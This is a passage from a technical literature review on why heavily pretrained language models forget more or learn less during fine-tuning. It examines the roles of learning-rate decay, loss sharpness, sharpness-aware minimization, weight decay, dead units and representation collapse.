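Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so a late checkpoint has both seen more text than an early one and trained with smaller steps. Comparing the two therefore can't show which difference made the late one fragile. If the schedule is the cause, a developer can change it and keep all the text, whereas a problem caused by the number of tokens would require training on less text and losing some of what it teaches.

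### From curvature to forgetting

Suppose post-training moves a model's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta$. The pretraining loss then changes by roughly $\nabla L^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of that loss. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, drop the first term because the gradient is small after long pretraining. This leaves

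$$L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

Forgetting is about half the squared distance moved times $\kappa$, the curvature in the direction of the move. A move of length 0.1 along a direction with curvature 20 raises the loss by 0.1. If the curvature triples, the same move raises the loss by 0.3, and a developer would have to shorten the move to about 0.058 to keep the increase at 0.1.

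The directional curvature $\kappa$ is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the move lies along each eigenvector. It can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, and its average over random directions is the trace divided by the number of weights. Because the direction of later fine-tuning is unknown during pretraining, researchers use both the largest eigenvalue and the trace to measure sharpness.

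### The edge of stability

The learning rate $\eta$ limits how sharp a model can become. For a single weight with curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the best value by $1-\eta h$, so the distance shrinks only if $h$ is below $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 250, each step leaves the weight 1.5 times as far from its best value as before.

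When a neural network is trained at a constant learning rate, the largest eigenvalue typically falls early on, then climbs to about $2/\eta$ and hovers there, as Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*. The climb is called progressive sharpening, and the hovering is called the edge of stability. Classical theory predicts that training will diverge beyond this limit, but in neural networks overshooting pushes the weights back toward flatter regions.

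Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises the cap on curvature tenfold, from about 6,700 at a rate of 0.0003 to about 67,000 at 0.00003. Decaying the rate to zero removes the cap. A higher cap allows the model to become sharper, but the curvature still needs time to grow.

Language models train with Adam, which rescales each weight's step, so the cap applies to a Hessian rescaled in the same way. For Adam with weight decay, Kalra and colleagues derive the threshold

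$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight decay and $\beta_1$ the share of the running gradient average that survives each step. At the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9 the last factor is 19. A weight decay of 0.1 is negligible next to $2/\eta$, so a tenfold decay still raises the threshold about tenfold. Rofin and colleagues caution that nobody has proved that language models follow this pattern, since they train on random batches and see most of their text only once.

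Measuring the largest eigenvalue of a big model's loss Hessian takes a lot of compute, and fast attention software often doesn't support the calculation. Kalra and colleagues instead look for the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which the next training step would raise the loss, and call $2/\eta_c$ the critical sharpness. They double or halve a trial rate until they bracket $\eta_c$, then narrow the bracket, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

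In OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness dropped early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens. It kept rising during mid-training, which used a further 50 billion tokens of selected data. This shows progressive sharpening in a model of realistic size, but it doesn't show whether the number of tokens or the learning-rate schedule caused the rise, because the learning rate fell throughout training after the warm-up. The smaller transformers that the team trained itself are more informative, because their sharpness held steady while the learning rate was constant and rose when the rate fell.

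The same tool can measure how far a fine-tuning step can go before it raises the loss on pretraining text. When the step came mostly from math data, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sharp in that direction as the losses on other tasks. Mixing in pretraining text reduced the difference, and a mixture with about 70% pretraining text allowed the largest step before any task got worse. Kalra and colleagues then trained on different mixtures for a billion tokens each. The best compromise between math and general knowledge used about 60% pretraining text, close to the predicted 70%. Math performance was best with large steps and little pretraining text, but general knowledge got worse.

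### Equal training loss, unequal damage

If the effect of fine-tuning depends on the product of curvature and step size, a sharp model should respond much as a flatter one does at a higher learning rate. In April 2026 Rofin and colleagues tested this, first by varying the learning rate. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH until the models overfitted. They compared the models at equal training loss, so a high rate couldn't look worse just because the model had fitted the data more closely.

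Every run lowered the average score on six tests of general ability, and higher learning rates lowered it more at the same training loss. Rofin and colleagues argue that distance can't easily explain the gap, because all the models had made the same progress on the fine-tuning objective. But weights with the same loss can lie at different distances from the starting point. For example, if a single weight starts 1 unit from its best value and $\eta h = 1.5$, one step moves it 1.5 units, to 0.5 beyond the best value, leaving 25% of the excess loss. Small steps reach the same loss after moving the weight 0.5 units. The large step moves it three times as far, so the quadratic formula gives nine times the forgetting.

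The team also measured how far the models' internal features drifted during fine-tuning. They recorded activations before and after, found the main directions in which each set varied, and computed the average angle between the two sets of directions, where zero means no drift. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. In Gemma 3, a second measure based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable features, agreed with the first almost perfectly.

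Most of the difference arose at the start of fine-tuning. In each of the first 100 updates, as the step got longer, the angle grew roughly in proportion, while the loss fell by less and less and could start rising again. Longer steps therefore caused more drift per unit of loss reduction. Starting from a later checkpoint at a fixed learning rate had the same effect as raising the rate.

A small regression network, in which each coefficient is the product of two trainable numbers, reproduced the pattern. It began with one set of useful inputs and had to learn a task that used a partly different set. A high learning rate erased many of the old inputs that the new task didn't need, while a low one kept more of them and fit the new data just as well. Among runs with the same learning rate, those that spent more time in sharp regions of the loss forgot more.

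### Sharpness from one checkpoint to the next

Rofin and colleagues tracked sharpness through pretraining by adding tiny random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. In a 14-million-parameter model, small enough for them to compute the largest eigenvalue as well, the two measures rose and fell together. Their noise test is close to the one Springer and colleagues used to demonstrate progressive sensitivity, so it bears directly on whether sensitivity depends on the number of tokens.

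Sharpness grew over pretraining in all five models examined. Two of them, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, are especially useful for this question because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of the run. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it began to fall. When successive SmolLM3 checkpoints were fine-tuned for 500 steps each, forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining. Drift had been constant until then in all four layers measured, and it jumped too.

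The developers chose when to start the learning-rate decay, so the timing suggests that the decay caused the rise. But developers often change the data at the same point. OLMo-2's mid-training, for example, combines a decay to zero with a new mixture of text.

Rofin and colleagues tried to answer this question by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining from a checkpoint at 3.8 million steps. They trained one copy for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. They trained a second copy at the same rate for 1,000 steps, then decayed the rate linearly to zero. If the decay raises sharpness, sharpness should have risen only in the second copy, but it changed similarly in both and even seemed to fall slightly.

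They suspect that the change to a different dataset disturbed the result, or that 2,000 steps were too few. The second explanation is plausible, since their decay covered 2 billion tokens, while SmolLM3's own decay covered about a trillion. Still, the one direct test they ran went against their account. They acknowledge that the link from decay to sharpness depends on earlier work and correlations, and that they can't claim causality, although they state in a heading that sharpening causes overtraining.

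Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues had already run a cleaner experiment on a smaller model, with 160 million parameters. They trained it at a constant learning rate and started separate decays from several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens, without changing the data. The largest eigenvalue rose sharply in every decay. The trace was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during the decay, closely matching the damage from rounding the weights. This is good evidence that decay itself increases curvature, at least at that size.

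The experiments with the peak learning rate also fit the formula for forgetting. After training at a higher peak rate, rounding moved the weights farther but raised the loss less, because the loss was flatter around them. Peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar losses at full precision, so the higher rate made the model more robust to rounding without much change in its full-precision loss.

Averaging checkpoints also produced a flatter model. An average of checkpoints from the constant phase was worse at full precision than a model with a decayed learning rate, but after rounding to 3 bits it had a lower loss than any of the decayed models. The final learning rate isn't the only factor, though. In one comparison, a cosine run with a much higher peak rate degraded less under 4-bit rounding than runs with a constant rate and a late decay, even though its rate fell very low.

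### Training for flatness

A stronger test is to change the sharpness of a model on purpose and see whether forgetting changes too. In May 2026 Watts and colleagues reported more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs of this kind. Their main tool was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. Each step first moves a short distance $\rho$ uphill, measures the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

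$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

The team used this gradient within AdamW, the standard form of Adam with weight decay. SAM needs two gradients per step, so it roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

The team pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters and fine-tuned them on code, two sets of math problems, instructions and music. They tried dozens of learning rates for each and recorded the lowest pretraining loss that a model could keep at each level of performance on the new task.

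The 60-million-parameter model gave the clearest result. After pretraining on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder, a dataset of code, raised the ordinary model's loss on web text by 0.5. It raised the SAM model's loss on web text by 0.1 when both models reached the same loss on code, which is 80% less forgetting. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model's loss was similar to the ordinary model's or slightly worse. SAM's advantage grew with longer pretraining and was smallest for the instruction data, perhaps because those data most resemble web text.

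Watts and colleagues compared models with the same base loss to check whether SAM helped only by slowing training, which would amount to stopping early. On three of the five datasets, ordinary models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving over the same range. A model can therefore get better at predicting text without becoming more fragile.

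Changing the learning-rate schedule also helped. At 192 billion tokens, higher peak rates gave a better balance of learning and forgetting, even when they made the base model worse. Damage from 4-bit rounding kept falling up to the highest rate tested, which was ten times the best rate for the base model. Decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but the shortest decay tested, 5%, gave the best results after fine-tuning.

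#### At one billion parameters

Because the decay phase matters so much, the team then used SAM only in that phase. In the 60-million-parameter model, this kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation. They also tried this on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, by running its 50-billion-token mid-training once with AdamW and once with SAM. The two base models averaged 43.2 and 42.9 across ten tests.

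After fine-tuning to a matched loss, the SAM model had forgotten 31% less on MetaMath, 22% less on StackMathQA and 35% less on the instruction data. It showed no gain on MusicPile, which is puzzling because music was among the datasets where SAM had helped the small models most. The team does not establish which properties of the new data determine whether flatness helps.

Rounding to 4 bits lowered the SAM model's average score 40% less than the ordinary model's. But about 80% of the difference between their average scores after rounding comes from the math problems of GSM8K, where the ordinary model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. The rounded models tied on some of the other nine tests, and the ordinary model was ahead on one.

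#### How well the quadratic formula predicts forgetting

Watts and colleagues also compared the forgetting they observed with the amount the formula predicts from each model's actual weight change. The prediction was usually too high, so it served as a rough upper bound. It was close for small fine-tuning learning rates, but got worse with larger rates and longer pretraining, and it was more accurate for SAM models. The formula helps explain why curvature matters, but it is a poor way to calculate how much a particular model will forget.

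The measured curvature changed as it should if the explanation is right. It grew along the direction of fine-tuning with the number of pretraining tokens, but it grew more slowly with SAM and was lower after pretraining at higher peak learning rates. The team concludes from this that SAM reduces forgetting by lowering the curvature in that direction, not by reducing how far fine-tuning moves the weights. However, fine-tuning two base models on the same data may move their weights in different directions, so the comparison reflects differences in direction as well as differences between the models.

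### Leaving out the decay

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared keeping the learning rate constant to the end of pre-training with six schedules that lowered it to zero or to a tenth of its peak. They used models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data, and chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. The table shows the difference between the constant-rate model and the best model trained with a lowered rate on each measure. A positive difference in loss means the constant-rate model did worse.

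| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Test average before fine-tuning | Test average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

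In all six comparisons, the undecayed model scored worse than the decayed models before fine-tuning and better afterward. This consistency is stronger evidence than the size of the lead. In the first row, the decayed models differ from one another by up to 0.9 points after fine-tuning, three times the undecayed model's advantage.

A model pretrained without learning-rate decay may gain some of the missed benefit during fine-tuning, which also uses small steps. That could explain why it catches up with a decayed model, but not why it overtakes one. Yano and colleagues point to sharpness, which they measured by the trace of the Hessian. In the one-billion-parameter models, sharpness was two to three times higher after a decay, both on pretraining text and on the fine-tuning data. Across the seven schedules, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71,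 but with so few schedules this could be due to chance.

The scores after fine-tuning combine instruction following with knowledge and other abilities, so they don't show whether the undecayed models learned more or forgot less. The study also reports each result relative to other schedules at the same token budget, which doesn't show whether an undecayed model would eventually get worse if trained on more tokens.

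### Tokens spent at low learning rates

The number of tokens still matters when every run ends at the same learning rate. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, and the models trained on more tokens were still easier to damage. The ordinary models of Watts and colleagues also became more fragile as the token budget increased from 12 to 192 billion. But they tuned the peak learning rate for each budget, and it fell from 0.001 for the shortest run to 0.0003 for the longest. They found that a lower peak makes a model more fragile, so some of the apparent effect of tokens probably comes from the learning rate.

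Longer runs also train on more tokens at low learning rates. A cosine schedule that ends at zero is below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of training, which is 0.8 billion tokens in a run of 4 billion and 26 billion in a run of 128 billion. If curvature takes time to grow after a falling learning rate raises its cap, the longer run will end up sharper, even though both finish at a rate of zero. This would reconcile the two sets of results, and it is consistent with the benefit of short decays and the failure of the brief SmolLM3 experiment.

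It remains a conjecture that the number of tokens has an effect of its own, apart from the optimizer settings. A good test would take several points in one run with a constant learning rate, start learning-rate decays of equal length from each, and then fine-tune the resulting models. If the models from later points forgot more, that would suggest tokens do have a separate effect. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues came close to this design with their 160-million-parameter runs and found that rounding the weights did similar damage at every token budget, but they didn't test fine-tuning. For now, the learning-rate schedule is the better-supported explanation for why SmolLM3 became fragile when it did, and the SAM results show that developers can offset much of the effect of long training without training on less text.

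Learning-rate decay explains slower learning less well. Zyphra's small models took longer to learn Vietnamese after very long training at a constant learning rate, so a network can lose some of its ability to learn without decay. Decay could still add to the problem by making the model sharper, since a sharper model requires smaller steps, which slow its progress in the flat directions. Kim and colleagues' experiment with invented facts fits this account, since most of the disadvantage of late OLMo checkpoints disappeared at the lowest fine-tuning learning rate.

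### Rising sharpness and lost directions

In continual learning, Lewandowski and colleagues associate loss of plasticity with a fall in the number of directions that have significant curvature. This can happen even as sharpness rises. For example, if training changes a loss's four Hessian eigenvalues from 10 each to 400, 1, 1 and 1, the sharpness rises fortyfold, while the number of curved directions, by the 99% rule, drops from four to one. Too large a step along the first direction would then do great damage, and learning along the other three would be slow.

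The count can also fall without any direction becoming flatter. If the first eigenvalue rose to 4,000 and the others stayed at 10, the count would again be one. Plain gradient descent would still be slower in the other three directions, because the steep direction limits the step size. Adam can partly compensate for this imbalance.

The two measurements also usually concern different losses. Forgetting depends on the curvature of the pretraining loss, whereas Lewandowski and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss on a new task just after the switch. A model's loss could be sharply curved on the old data and flat on the new. Yano and colleagues found that decay raised sharpness on both kinds of data, which makes this less likely to be true of decayed models in general. However, they measured sharpness with a trace, which doesn't show how many directions contribute to it.

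Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the 25 largest eigenvalues all rose while the learning rate decayed. At a constant rate, only the very largest did, early in training, and the rest stayed low. The general rise during decay differs from the collapse seen in continual learning, so decay may make a model easier to damage without removing the directions it needs for new tasks. Lost directions could still explain the slower learning at a constant rate, but 25 eigenvalues from a model with 160 million weights are far too few to tell. To find out, researchers would need to measure many more eigenvalues, using the loss on a new task, at successive checkpoints of a run with a constant learning rate.

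## Do language models show the internal signs, and does treating them help?

If loss of plasticity makes heavily pretrained models fragile, the damage seen in small networks should appear in language models too. Some units should stop responding, weights should keep growing, and representations should collapse into a few directions. These signs should get worse as pretraining continues, and removing them should improve fine-tuning. Researchers have measured all three signs in language models, but few of them then fine-tuned the models to check whether the signs mattered.

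### Inactive units

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLUs, so a unit that is off outputs exactly zero. The team ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through the models and counted the feed-forward units that never switched on. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of these units never switched on.

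These dead units don't look like a sign of lost plasticity. Larger models had more of them, but under the hypothesis, small models should be at the greatest risk. The dead units were also confined to the first half of each network, where many of the live units respond only to a particular word. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle simple patterns, and that a large model has enough units to use one for each pattern. Units that seem dead may also respond to something too rare to appear in the test text. The team studied finished models and did not fine-tune them.

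Most newer models use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which give a small output even for a negative input. A GELU unit with an input of −2 outputs about −0.05, and the slope there is about −0.09, so its incoming weights still get a gradient roughly a tenth the size they would at a slope of 1. These small outputs can matter. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), setting only the negative inputs of a small group of units to zero made models much worse at grammar, while doing the same to many more units outside that group left grammar largely intact.

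Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted a unit in these newer models as dead if its output stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 across a whole dataset. The GELU unit above is dead by that rule, although it can still learn. The table includes their counts at 16-bit precision, along with counts for two models from a 2026 study that used a stricter rule.

| Model | Part of the model | Inactive units |
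|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B (ReLU) | first layer | 23% |
| Phi-2 (GELU) | first layer | 22% |
| Llama 2-7B (SiLU) | first layer | 0.05% |
| Mistral-7B (SiLU) | first layer | 0.02% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and 7B (SiLU) | first layer | 0.00% |
| Rnj-1, 8.3 billion parameters | all layers | 1.1% |
| Laguna-XS.2, 33 billion parameters | first layer | 29% |

Llama 2-7B was trained on about 14 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, but Singh and Sajjad found almost no dead units in the only layers they checked, which were the first, middle and last. In the Zyphra models, most of the dormant units were in one layer near the end, which a check of three layers could easily miss.

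The last two rows come from Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, who trace dead units to the optimizer. Both models trained with Muon, an increasingly popular alternative to Adam. Muon takes the running average of a weight matrix's gradient, splits it into singular vectors and singular values, and sets every singular value to 1:

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta W = -\eta\, UV^\top$$

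In a feed-forward layer's input matrices, each row holds one unit's incoming weights. Dewulf and colleagues prove that the squared length of row $i$ of the update $UV^\top$ is at most $\|M_i\|^2/\sigma_{\min}^2$, where $M_i$ is that unit's row of the gradient average $M$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $M$. A unit with a very small gradient therefore gets a very small update. It keeps contributing little, so its gradient stays small. Adam is less prone to this because it scales each weight's step separately.

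In the team's 340-million-parameter model, the units split into a group with normal updates and a group with almost none. The split formed early and the distribution then stayed mostly the same for the rest of training, whereas damage caused by long training would have kept spreading. In Rnj-1, more than 99% of the dead units were the same ones on web text, code and mathematics, so they weren't units that activate only on a particular kind of data.

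Their own optimizer, Aurora, gives every unit in these matrices an update of equal length, and it prevented dead units in all their experiments. In a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on eight tests from 56.0 to 57.2. Nearly all of that gain came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score rose from 29.7 to 38.8. The team evaluated only the base models, so we don't know whether preventing dead units helps in fine-tuning.

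### Growing weights

Transformer weights do grow during training. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) measured 104 checkpoints of T5, a 220-million-parameter model, and found that the length of its weight vector increased with the square root of the number of training steps. Steps of equal length would produce the same curve if they were at right angles to the weights, as they are in a normalized network. At a constant learning rate, training for a hundred times as many steps would then make the weights ten times as long and each step a tenth as large relative to them.

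Merrill and colleagues studied saturation, the state a network approaches as its weights grow without limit. A saturated network can compute fewer functions than an ordinary one. To measure how close real models were to saturation, they multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the internal representations before and after. A similarity of 1 means that the direction of the representations did not change. The similarity was at least 0.9 in T5's last layer and reached 1.00 in small transformers that the team trained.

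T5 and its contemporaries fine-tuned well, as their developers intended, although this alone would suggest that they were rigid. RoBERTa was more saturated than BERT, an older model with nearly the same architecture, and Merrill and colleagues suspect that its longer pretraining is why. Yet RoBERTa generally performs better after fine-tuning. Merrill and colleagues ran no fine-tuning tests themselves, and in the Zyphra models weight growth did not match the decline in learning.

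### Collapsing representations

Representation collapse is most clearly linked to small models and long training. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters got worse at predicting their pretraining text toward the end of training. Pythia-160M, trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, scored 79.6% on a set of science questions at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last. In models of that size and smaller, the last layer's representations abruptly began to point in similar directions at about the same time as the decline.

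Godey and colleagues blame the output matrix, which turns a representation of $d$ numbers into scores for tens of thousands of tokens. If $d$ is small, the matrix cannot produce every pattern of scores that the language requires. To test this, they froze several larger models and trained new output matrices of limited rank. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size. This explanation concerns a model's width, and so its capacity, more than its ability to learn. Godey and colleagues did not fine-tune the collapsed models.

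A later experiment suggests that the collapse is partly specific to Pythia. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) copied the configuration of Pythia-14M but ran attention and the feed-forward layer one after the other instead of in parallel. Their model neither collapsed nor got worse. Another version, trained on fewer tokens in small batches, ended with a much lower effective rank in its output matrix and still didn't get worse.

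The same team trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters, and fine-tuned them on Python code. The effective rank of the output matrix did not reliably predict how well a model learned the code or how much it forgot. In the 4-million-parameter models, however, a lower rank went with more damage from rounding. Kulkarni and colleagues also report that training on more tokens raised the rank. But they kept the number of steps constant by using larger batches for larger token budgets, and larger batches raise the rank by themselves.

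Small models do not seem to freeze, either. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) found in *Tending Towards Stability* that nearly all layers of larger models settle within the first 20% of training, while the layers of small models settle more slowly and less steadily, especially if their weights have a low effective rank.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) directly linked the rank of representations to fine-tuning in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They recorded the last layer's activations on many texts and computed an effective rank from the variance in each direction. In Pythia and OLMo-2 models, the rank dropped during the learning-rate warm-up, grew two- to threefold, then fell again. Answers to factual questions improved most during this second fall, so a falling rank can accompany useful learning.

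They then fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH. Checkpoints with more pretraining had higher rank and fit held-out examples of the same data better, but their AlpacaEval win rate fell from 14% to 9%. If collapse had caused the drop, rank should have fallen too. The win rate is also hard to interpret because the competing answers came from checkpoints fine-tuned on a different instruction dataset. Those checkpoints may have improved with pretraining while the ones fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH stayed the same.

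Post-training also changes the rank. In an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised it, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered it. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition math problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. It had learned what the rewards favored, but its answers had become less varied, which resembles the exploration problem seen after long supervised fine-tuning.

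Effective rank may also be a poor summary of what a model can use. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B's representations reduced its accuracy on science questions from 84% to 23%, while removing only those ten gave an accuracy of 85%. The weaker directions contribute little to effective rank, but they held the information needed to answer the questions.

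### Pretraining with stronger weight decay

Weight decay directly limits weight growth, so varying it can test how deliberately changing that sign affects fine-tuning, which none of these measurements does. Han and colleagues pretrained models that differed only in weight decay, then fine-tuned them all in the same way. They used Llama-2 models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and an OLMo-2 model with about 1.5 billion, which its developers call 1B. The runs ranged from 10 billion to 210 billion tokens.

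Six of the twelve fine-tuning tasks required step-by-step reasoning, five tested language and common sense, and one tested safety. The team scored both single answers and sets of 16 answers on the reasoning tasks. Language model pretraining usually uses a weight decay of 0.1, but larger values were better for fine-tuning in every model.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss | Weight decay with the best reasoning after fine-tuning |
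|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, some extra weight decay also improved the base model, so part of the benefit may come from a better start. In the longer OLMo-2 run, the benefit appeared without a better start. Pretraining loss rose from 2.6088 with a weight decay of 0.1 to 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0, but the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 both did better on reasoning after fine-tuning than the model trained with 0.1.

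The model trained with the largest weight decay, 1.0, averaged 56% on five language tests before fine-tuning, compared with 61% and 60% for the other two. Han and colleagues conclude that weight decay does not seem to affect these earlier abilities, which is fair for 0.3 but not for 1.0. Their more plastic models also sometimes dropped further on earlier tests during fine-tuning, but they usually still scored higher on them afterwards.

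A single fine-tuning setup might have suited some models better than others, so the team varied the settings. They took four OLMo-2 models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and fine-tuned each on two math and reasoning datasets, using every combination of three learning rates, three batch sizes and three weight decay values, for 216 runs in all. Models pretrained with more weight decay did better even when each model got its best combination of settings. The advantage also held across three pretraining learning rates. This comparison is much better controlled than most in this literature, though the team did not repeat it at 140 tokens per parameter.

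#### The safety test

For the safety task, Han and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples. They then gave it 100 harmful requests, and a separate model rated each answer from 0 (harmless) to 4. They report that stronger weight decay was an advantage on this task too.

This is one of the few experiments to connect a treatment for lost plasticity with alignment training. However, a model can also score low on harmfulness because it is too weak to give a useful harmful answer, which is a real possibility when its pretraining loss is worse. The test also measures behavior straight after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether further training would undo the safer behavior, which is the failure that elasticity is meant to explain.

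#### Better learning without a decline

A benefit from weight decay doesn't prove that the default models had lost plasticity. Han and colleagues compared finished models with one another, not early and late checkpoints of one run. By the Zyphra formula, a one-billion-parameter model begins to decline at about 1,800 tokens per parameter, roughly 13 times as many as in their longest run. If that estimate is right, stronger weight decay improved learning in models that had not yet begun to lose plasticity.

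The best weight decay value fell from 1.0 to 0.3 in the longer run, but the total shrinkage applied about doubled, because weight decay acts at every step and the longer run had seven times as many steps. The lower value is therefore not evidence that longer training needs less protection.

### Low rank in weights and in representations

Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the rank of some attention matrices. In small networks, low rank often accompanies lost plasticity, but the lower-rank models in this study learned better. Weight decay affects the rank of a model's weights differently from the rank of its representations.

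| Quantity | What it describes | Effect of stronger weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the query-key matrix | how an attention head decides which tokens to use | falls by about half at 1.0 |
| Rank of the value-projection matrix | what the head passes on from those tokens | stays close to full at 1.0 |
| Rank of the output matrix | how representations become scores for the next token | rises |
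| Rank of last-layer representations | how varied the model's internal states are across texts | little change |

The first two rows come from Han and colleagues and the last two from Kulkarni and colleagues, whose models were much smaller. Loss of plasticity in small networks concerns how varied the internal states are. But an attention head can use a simple rule to choose tokens while the states it reads and writes remain varied.

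The query-key matrix loses rank because it is a product of two matrices and weight decay shrinks each one. Suppose one direction in the product has strength $s = ab$, with $a$ from one matrix and $b$ from the other. For a given $s$, the penalty $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest when $a$ and $b$ both equal $\sqrt{s}$, which makes it $2s$. Reducing a direction's strength by 0.1 therefore lowers the penalty by 0.2, whether the direction is strong or weak. Directions vanish if they improve prediction by less than they add to the penalty. A squared penalty on the product itself would be $s^2$, which would barely shrink weak directions.

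Han and colleagues conjecture that this keeps attention from fitting noise in the pretraining text. Too low a rank does seem to hurt, though. In the Llama-2 models, the value-projection matrix kept its rank up to a weight decay of 1.0. At higher weight decay, its rank collapsed and performance dropped sharply.

### How weight decay might help

Weight decay could improve fine-tuning just by raising the effective learning rate, the size of a step relative to the weights. Suppose each optimizer step in a normalized network has length $\eta s$ and is at right angles to the weights. It adds $\eta^2 s^2$ to their squared length, while a weight decay of $\lambda$ removes about $2\eta\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. When the two balance,

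$$\|\theta\| = s\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \frac{\eta s}{\|\theta\|} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 makes the norm of the weights about 3.2 times smaller, so fine-tuning at a given learning rate changes the weights about 3.2 times as much relative to their size. A developer could get the same effect from the default model by raising the fine-tuning learning rate. The 216-run comparison varied the learning rate sixfold, which is more than enough to make up the difference, and the advantage of higher weight decay remained. Larger fine-tuning steps are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

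The larger relative steps during pretraining could still matter, because they may lead to a flatter region of the loss, as a higher peak learning rate does. Han and colleagues did not measure sharpness, but flatness should mainly reduce forgetting, and their more plastic models sometimes forgot more. Kulkarni and colleagues' results also fit poorly with flatness, since their models with low weight decay tended to have the best loss on pretraining text after learning Python. In both studies, weight decay seems to help learning more than retention.

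Tests of this will have to measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights. In a normalized network, dividing the weights by 3.2 without changing the function multiplies the ordinary curvature by about ten. A model trained with strong weight decay could therefore look sharper even if changes of the same relative size did it no more harm than they did other models.

Han and colleagues offer two explanations besides attention rank. Stronger weight decay reduced the gap between a model's loss on its training text and on new text, so the models may have memorized fewer details. It also made information easier to read from the representations. Linear classifiers trained on each layer's activations to recognize the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles were more accurate in models with more weight decay. The classifiers' accuracy correlated closely with the models' performance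 after fine-tuning.

If weight decay helps because it produces better features, it gives the model a head start on related tasks, which is different from keeping its weights easy to change. Training on arbitrary targets, as Lyle and colleagues did with small networks, would separate the two, because good features for news topics should help little there. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) calls for measures that predict plasticity without compute-intensive fine-tuning. The accuracy of such classifiers looks like a better candidate than the effective rank of the output matrix.

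### Resetting parts of a language model

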